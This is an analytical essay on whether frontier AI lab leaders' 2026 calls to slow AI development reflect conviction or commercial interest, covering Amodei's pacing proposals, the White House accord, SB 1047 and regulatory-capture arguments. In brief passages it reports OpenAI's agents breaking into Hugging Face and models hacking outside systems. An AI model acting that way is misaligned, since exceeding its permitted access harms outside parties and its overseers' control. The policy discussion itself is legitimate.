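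Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that the second step is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Companies could therefore start the first step without governments, but not the limits that would slow them all down.

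Musk replied "Dario is right", and Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised similar outside oversight. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, interpreted this as three chief executives calling for a global slowdown. That interpretation was generous, because neither reply named a limit, a date or a bill, and agreeing that everyone should slow down does not commit anyone to do so first. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July petition.

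Trump answered the next day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen", and saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The leaders disagreed with him on a factual question, how likely a disaster is, and their near-agreement with one another did not change his mind.

Some supporters of regulation were also unimpressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, with Amodei in a leading part. This is a little unfair to Amodei's proposal, since it gives governments a role and Anthropic asked them to make the first step compulsory. But as long as governments decline that role, only the companies set the pace, so Karpf's objection applies to what happened.

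### One day in Washington

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology executives. Afterwards he announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding".

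The idea for the pledge reportedly came from Zuckerberg. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation at the previous week's state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then talked to Huang and sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests. All the sources are anonymous, but two news organisations independently reported the same account, one of them citing five people familiar with the meeting. Microsoft's heads and Amazon's founder came to the lunch, but neither company signed.

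One executive who had played down the danger got a presidential signature in about a week, while more than 1,200 worried employees had waited two months for an answer. His seat at the dinner helped, as did the draft itself, which had no penalties or timetable and made each company responsible for its own safety. Trump had promised that same day never to "stifle" the technology, and *'We can't stifle it': Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police'* (Kinnard, 2026) quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Personal access probably decided whose draft he signed, but it is unlikely that anyone at the table could have got him to sign a limit on AI progress.

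Amodei's side got some of what it wanted. The accord includes outside evaluators, the first step of the plan he had published 17 days earlier, and a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, but Sacks treated it as complete and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

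On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report serious incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Cruz's objection was enough to block the bill.

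Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets a single senator block a bill without a vote, so the outcome doesn't show how many senators opposed compulsory access. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing before deployment in a newspaper article that day. Cruz didn't dismiss the danger either. He said that the bill gave the board too much power, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal law must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. The Speaker promised "steady hands at the wheel" but didn't commit to any particular legislation. Two weeks earlier, some House Democrats had asked him to delay the coming recess until Congress passed safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported.

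### The agenda moved, the decision did not

Cruz's record is good evidence that the agenda changed. In September 2025 he was offering AI companies waivers from federal rules. A year later he was writing a bill on catastrophic risks from AI with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. The administration made a similar shift, from revoking Biden's order to asking for reviews before release.

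It's harder to say how much of this the leaders' agreement caused, because the most alarming events of 2026 happened at the same time. The order of events suggests that agreement mattered less than the incidents. The White House brought in Amodei and warned the banks in April, when Anthropic was largely on its own. The petition and the September endorsements came later and led only to a private framework and a voluntary pledge. But officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic, and they learned from OpenAI that its own agents were behind the July breach. The administration may still depend on the labs to learn what their models can do, even when it refuses their advice.

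The near-agreement also covered less than it seemed to. The people who wanted to slow down had not agreed on a bill, so a senator could oppose Warner's without contradicting anything that Altman, Amodei and Musk had jointly requested. Outside Washington, their companies sometimes worked against rules of this kind. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in Massachusetts and other states. When a chief executive asks for restraint and the company's lobbyist then asks for amendments, an official can reasonably wonder which request to follow. Because different companies wanted different things, it is also harder to argue that the industry has captured the government.

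In November Amodei tried to be more specific. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond the federal law in most areas and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. These conditions put Amodei at odds with Cruz, who wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but thinks even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy is "woefully inadequate".

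Whatever Congress passes may look quite different. Semafor reported that the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and Cruz said it was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That would cover two dangers on which the labs and national security officials already agree, but perhaps leave out the one that most worried the petition's signers. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before the public could read it, so the labs may have more influence over its details than they had over whether Congress acted.

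### Other people use the warnings

Lab leaders can't control who repeats their warnings or what conclusions others draw from them. Karpf took Amodei's September essay as a reason to stop trusting Amodei with so much power. Roll Call reported that when Warner brought his bill to the Senate floor, two other Democrats spoke for it. Andy Kim pointed to safety incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Brian Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would restrain themselves without a law.

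Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". But a critic can accept much of what he says about the danger and still reject his belief that careful companies can manage it. Such critics have plenty to quote, including Anthropic's prospectus for investors, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies write such documents carefully because shareholders can sue over them, so Anthropic could hardly dismiss the warning as publicity if a critic used it to argue for a stricter law than the company wanted.

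## Whether conviction or commercial interest explains the labs' positions

The heads of several AI companies have asked governments for rules that their companies would have to follow. Some observers think they are afraid of the technology, and others think they expect to profit from the rules. A sincere chief executive and a calculating one would often ask for the same thing, so a single request is weak evidence of motive. But they would probably change their minds at different times and object to different clauses, so the dates and details of the labs' requests are useful evidence.

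### What each explanation predicts

If conviction explains the labs' positions, leaders should have held those positions before they stood to profit from them. They should revise them when the evidence changes, and keep to them even when doing so loses the company sales or political favour. If commercial interest is the better explanation, a company's positions should shift with its competitive standing. A company in the lead would want barriers that make it harder for rivals to catch up, and a company would become less enthusiastic about a rule as the rule came closer to applying to its own products.

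Both sets of predictions have exceptions. An executive who fears AI can oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and one motivated by profit can accept a small burden to look responsible.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a mixed case he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. A politician could please both groups while talking only about morality. DuPont and environmentalists formed a similar pair in 1986 over limits on CFCs.

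The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" to AI in June 2023, calling chief executives who wanted regulation the bootleggers. But in AI, one person can support regulation out of both conviction and commercial interest. A bootlegger's support doesn't make a law bad either, since the Baptists may be right about drink. The two groups disagree mainly about details, such as whether the police should arrest people who sell whisky illegally on Sundays.

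### OpenAI and the European AI Act

OpenAI's early lobbying in Europe fits the commercial explanation fairly well. TIME reported in June 2023, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022 about the draft AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, a label that brings testing, documentation and human oversight duties. Its approach would have placed more of those duties on companies that used a model for something risky, such as hiring.

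In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. Eight days later, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within two days.

Altman's positions were logically compatible. GPT-3 was far less capable than the systems he wanted governments to license, and someone who fears only future models can reasonably object to heavy duties on weak ones. But the American agency did not exist, while the European rules were about to cover products that OpenAI was selling. Wei and colleagues also cite several accounts of other companies fighting the regulation of general-purpose models in the AI Act.

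The final Act gave makers of general-purpose models separate duties instead of treating the models as high-risk by default. This helped all of these makers, including those who let people download their models. When the European code of practice came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first three companies already did much of what the code required by then, so they had to change fairly little to sign.

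### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, is a better test because it came close to becoming law and would have bound all the main labs. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

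OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would drive engineers and companies out of California and that Congress should handle the issue. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Musk said it was a tough call but supported the bill, even though it would have covered xAI.

Anthropic's position on California's SB 1047 fell between support and opposition. In July 2024 it asked legislators to remove powers that would have let the state act against careless developers before anyone was harmed, and to rely more on liability afterwards. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

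OpenAI's stance fits the commercial explanation. Fifteen months after asking Congress for licences, it opposed a milder law that might have passed. Preferring one national standard to 50 state ones is a respectable reason, but Congress had no comparable bill near a vote. Anthropic's letters are harder to interpret. The company helped weaken enforcement powers that a sincere advocate of regulation would want to keep, but then supported the weaker bill more than its largest rivals did.

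Small developers had little to fear from SB 1047, which had a $100 million threshold, but developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, had more reason to worry. Once a company publishes a model, it can no longer watch how people use it or switch it off, as it could if the model ran only on its own computers. Under the bill, the company could also have remained responsible for versions that others had cheaply modified. Meta was the largest American developer of open models, so its opposition fits both its interests and its stated belief in open research.

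More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill. Some were arguing against their own employers, and many held shares in the companies it would have burdened.

### From opposing binding rules to asking for them

The labs' later positions form a rough pattern.

| Date | Position | Who would probably gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
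| May 2023 | Altman asks for licences | Established companies, if licences are slow or costly to get |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 | Large developers in general, and open ones most |
| May 2025 | Altman tells senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | Large developers |
| September 2025 | Anthropic endorses SB 53, California's transparency law | Companies that already publish safety policies |
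| June 2026 | Amodei asks for compulsory outside tests and a power to block models | Companies that can afford the tests; closed models over open ones |
| September 2026 | Amodei asks for limits on the pace of progress, and Altman and Musk agree | Depends on how governments design the limits |

Altman's change of position between 2023 and 2025 is the hardest to explain by conviction. No new evidence had shown that powerful AI was safer than he had thought, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model, and the new administration disliked regulation. Altman may sincerely have come to fear losing to China more than he feared the technology, though that view would also have suited his company's interests at the time.

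Amodei moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to wait for harm before acting, and two years later Amodei wanted the government to stop dangerous models before release. He attributes the change to better evidence about the risks, especially Mythos's hacking ability, which outsiders have confirmed. However, Karpf points out that by September 2026 Anthropic was also winning the AI race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. Amodei might have asked for stricter rules out of conviction after Mythos, or out of commercial interest once Anthropic was ahead. The timing doesn't show which, because Mythos and Anthropic's lead came within a few months of each other.

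Some details of Amodei's proposals suggest commercial interest, and others suggest conviction. The power to reverse a release would work against a closed model but could do little about an open one that thousands of people had already downloaded, so open developers would face greater risk at release. Amodei also wants drug regulators to move faster, which would make AI more valuable to drug companies. On the other hand, he suggests taxing "relevant companies" to help fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He also says AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, which Anthropic has pledged to do. The pledge is better evidence of conviction than the tax proposal, because a company risks little by suggesting a tax that Congress is unlikely to pass.

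### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought would hurt start-ups. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said the following month that people were using dubious studies to scare the public "so that open source models are regulated out of existence".

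A conservative column, The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), offers a historical precedent. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. This left passengers with fewer choices and protected the existing airlines from competition. A licensing agency for AI could similarly protect the existing labs, even if the people who proposed it were thinking only about safety.

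Other critics think AI companies may not need to take over a regulator. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business created the regulations and already controls them, so it has no need to capture them. This describes state laws built on companies' own safety policies reasonably well. The law professor Elettra Bietti and the political scientist Anne Bellon argue that governments have come to depend on AI companies for information and infrastructure, which lets the companies shape the law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture* (2026). Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describe governments as complicit in the industry's interference.

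Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, extends the criticism to the labs' allies. In a 2025 paper, she and Sarah Myers West objected that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over decisions about how much risk to human life is acceptable. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers work to thresholds that society has accepted, and Khlaaf and West want democratic deliberation to set the thresholds for AI too. An evaluator who honestly tests a model against the developer's own threshold may still leave the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the developer.

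Together, these criticisms make a serious case that does not depend on anyone lying. The companies know the most about the danger, lawmakers take the text of the law from the companies' policies, people who share the companies' assumptions check the results, and the rules are hardest on rivals that give their models away.

The claim that start-ups would be harmed is the weakest part of the case. In reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The exemption makes the law a poor way to keep small companies out of the market, though it could still discourage one from growing past the threshold.

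The critics also have commercial interests. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for a company that had built its strategy on open models. Wei and colleagues name both among commentators whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Weak rules can count as capture too, so a company that lobbied for a single permissive national law could also be guilty of capture if the lobbying succeeded and the public was worse off.

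People can accept much of the criticism without rejecting regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture poorly explains why companies would ask to be slowed down. An airline that controlled its regulator would keep new airlines out but would hardly ask for limits on its own flights. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the standard theory does not fit (Cowen 2026).

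The writer Cory Doctorow gives the best answer to Tabarrok, arguing that a slowdown is what the companies need. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) starts from how easily customers can change chatbots. Makers of AI gadgets told him that they could switch suppliers with a click, and many of OpenAI's best customers left when Anthropic released a better model. Each company therefore has to keep paying for new models to hold on to its customers. The companies would save a great deal of money if they all stopped, but antitrust law forbids such a deal, and Chinese open models, which are only about four months behind, would catch up. Doctorow argues that if the government accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, it could permit the deal and ban the Chinese models.

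Part of the plan Doctorow describes has real support. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who favours an industry consortium with narrow exemptions from antitrust law and the power to enforce coordinated delays. Hammond wants it because he fears that automated research could produce a leap in capability every 24 hours. He lists safety and security practices, but not prices, among the things the companies could share.

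A halt might not be profitable, though. If every company offered a similar model and customers could still switch easily, they would have to compete on price. The plan Doctorow describes works only if the companies can also fix prices or keep cheap open models off the market. Large technology companies have colluded before, and Doctorow gives the example of their secret agreements not to hire one another's engineers. But a government could let AI companies agree on delays while still forbidding them to fix prices.

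The kind of limit also matters a great deal. Suppose each lab improves its models by one step a month, and the leader has reached step 24 and its rival step 20.

| Limit | What happens to the leader's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody may go beyond step 24 | The rival draws level in four months |
| Everyone may advance only a quarter of a step a month | The rival stays four steps behind and needs 16 months to reach step 24 |
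| The same speed limit, but only for the leader's country, with the rival abroad | The rival draws level in a little over five months |

A cap on how capable models can be helps labs that are behind. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to stop training anything stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had just incorporated xAI, which had no model. A limit on how fast every lab can advance protects the leader instead, so Tabarrok's argument doesn't rule out a selfish motive for requesting one. If that limit applies in only one country, however, the leader has a strong reason to want foreign rivals slowed or shut out too.

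Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier proposed speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The labs closest to automating their research would reach the limits first while others kept catching up, so Anthropic would lose some of its advantage. His proposal for pacing the frontier as a whole could either reduce or preserve that advantage, depending on what governments wrote into it.

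### Sincere rivals

Cowen himself thinks the leaders mean what they say and also badly want to win. He draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose about the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom thinks the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. They already have plenty of money. Each believes the world would be better off if his own company built such AI first, so the same actions serve both his ambition and his altruism. On this view, they worry about safety but worry more about losing the race.

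Cowen suggests watching the companies' investment in computing power, because it costs real money. In September 2026, that investment was still growing despite talk of a slowdown. This is good evidence that none of the leaders thought their company should stop alone. It is weaker evidence about their sincerity, because a company also needs computers to serve its existing customers, and a company that hopes for a joint slowdown has no reason to cut back before its rivals agree.

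The theory also explains why people with such similar expectations, such as Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund opposing campaigns.

### Fears older than the companies

The timing of Amodei's fear of superintelligence clearly supports conviction, since he could not have invented the fear to protect a company he had not yet founded. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points to the 62-page record of an evening in October 2013 when Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology.

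Amodei's preferred remedy is also old. In a 2017 podcast he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could learn to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking in response, "How do we win?" This is one participant's memory of a meeting years earlier, but the proposal resembles what Amodei asked for in 2026 closely enough to be evidence against the idea that he designed the slowdown to suit Anthropic's stock-market plans.

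Alexander's conclusion that all the theories of a corporate plot are "clearly false" goes further than the evidence supports. Amodei's old fears show that he didn't make up the danger, but a sincere person can still prefer the version of a remedy that suits his company. Amodei's fears also show nothing about Zuckerberg, who dismissed such concerns in 2017.

Companies' promises to stop are a harder test of conviction, because keeping them could cost a great deal. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders quoted such promises in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, which *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. Meta had promised in 2025 to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had promised to halt until it had strong safeguards. Sanders said the time had come to keep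 these promises and asked the companies to pause.

None of the labs paused everything. OpenAI did halt parts of its work on Astra and locked the model down after rating it "Critical", roughly as its policy required. Anthropic had already removed its promise to stop even if other labs did not. Amodei thinks a unilateral pause would only hand the lead to someone less careful. He probably believes this sincerely, but it is also the belief that does the least harm to Anthropic's business.

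### A warning in a prospectus

Anthropic's draft prospectus, which leaked in September 2026, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, according to Basu, citing Reuters. Some cynics think such warnings are advertising, because AI powerful enough to cause human extinction should also be able to do office work.

The prospectus does little to settle the question. American companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks, and their lawyers have good reason to list too many. An insincere company whose chief executive had spent years talking about catastrophe would have printed the same warning as a sincere one. Raising the money is also consistent with both explanations, because someone who thinks a careful company must stay in front needs vast sums for computers, and so does someone who wants to be rich.

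Altman said that month that OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay was less of a sacrifice than it appears, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Neither company's finances show what would happen if safety and revenue clearly conflicted after a share offering. Directors of a listed company answer to many shareholders who bought the stock for the return and haven't followed the debate about superintelligence.

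### Whether the leaders change their minds

Haas would expect members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. No lab leader has withdrawn, but the evidence has given them little reason to. Models have become more capable roughly as the leaders predicted, and nobody has run a test that could show a future system to be safe.

Smaller claims have failed, and some of the people who made them responded well. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior researcher, held back the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages and watched for abuse. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the full model. It was reasonable for OpenAI to keep its general worry after giving up this specific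 prediction, because GPT-2's harmlessness was weak evidence about much stronger models.

Amodei's reversal on slowing down also counts in his favour under the withdrawal test, since he said what had changed his mind. Altman supported licences in 2023 but warned against approval requirements in 2025, and this change does not count in his favour because competition and politics had changed more than the evidence of danger.

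### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A company is more likely to notice that it is wrong if its employees can say so. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

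The researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published the letter. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details about the objection. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) also reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, which the company disputes.

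Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company that handles dangerous models needs secrecy rules, and a safety researcher can break them. But OpenAI's accusation is vague, while the researchers' account is fairly specific, at least about their work. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they may also discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI described their removal had already discouraged open disagreement.

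The timing made matters worse for OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, the New York Times had reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. Until 2024, OpenAI had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Altman apologised when this became public, and the company dropped the practice.

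Employees still disagree with their companies in public. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed the July petition on pacing AI, then said it was too gentle. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment in which Thomas put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, well above Amodei's published estimate of 10–25% for a catastrophe. Anthropic evidently tolerates employees who are more frightened than their chief executive. It would be a stronger sign of openness if someone could as easily tell its leaders that the danger is exaggerated, or that the company should not exist. Jacob Coxon made the second kind of criticism only on leaving.

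### Researchers without shares

Commercial interest explains the positions of the labs' allies much less well. Yoshua Bengio does not run an AI company and would not profit from a licence for OpenAI. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. It would be odd for so many people without a commercial stake to share this fear if it were a sales technique.

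Some allies have put their views ahead of money, which suggests they sincerely hold them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, at a possible cost of $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic.

The line between leaders and allies is less clear than Alexander suggests. He lists Geoffrey Hinton as a scientist unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Former employees often keep shares. People at nonprofits depend on donors who may have money in AI companies. Researchers who have never owned shares can also gain jobs, grants and prestige when governments take their subject seriously.

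These rewards give allies a reason to stress the danger, but usually not to protect a particular company. Some allies now ask for more than the companies want. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, argued in August 2026 that it was not rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that one lab's decision to stop would make it easier for others to follow. Irving used to work at two such labs and shares most of their leaders' beliefs about the danger, but he rejects the belief their businesses depend on, that a careful company should keep going because a careless one would.
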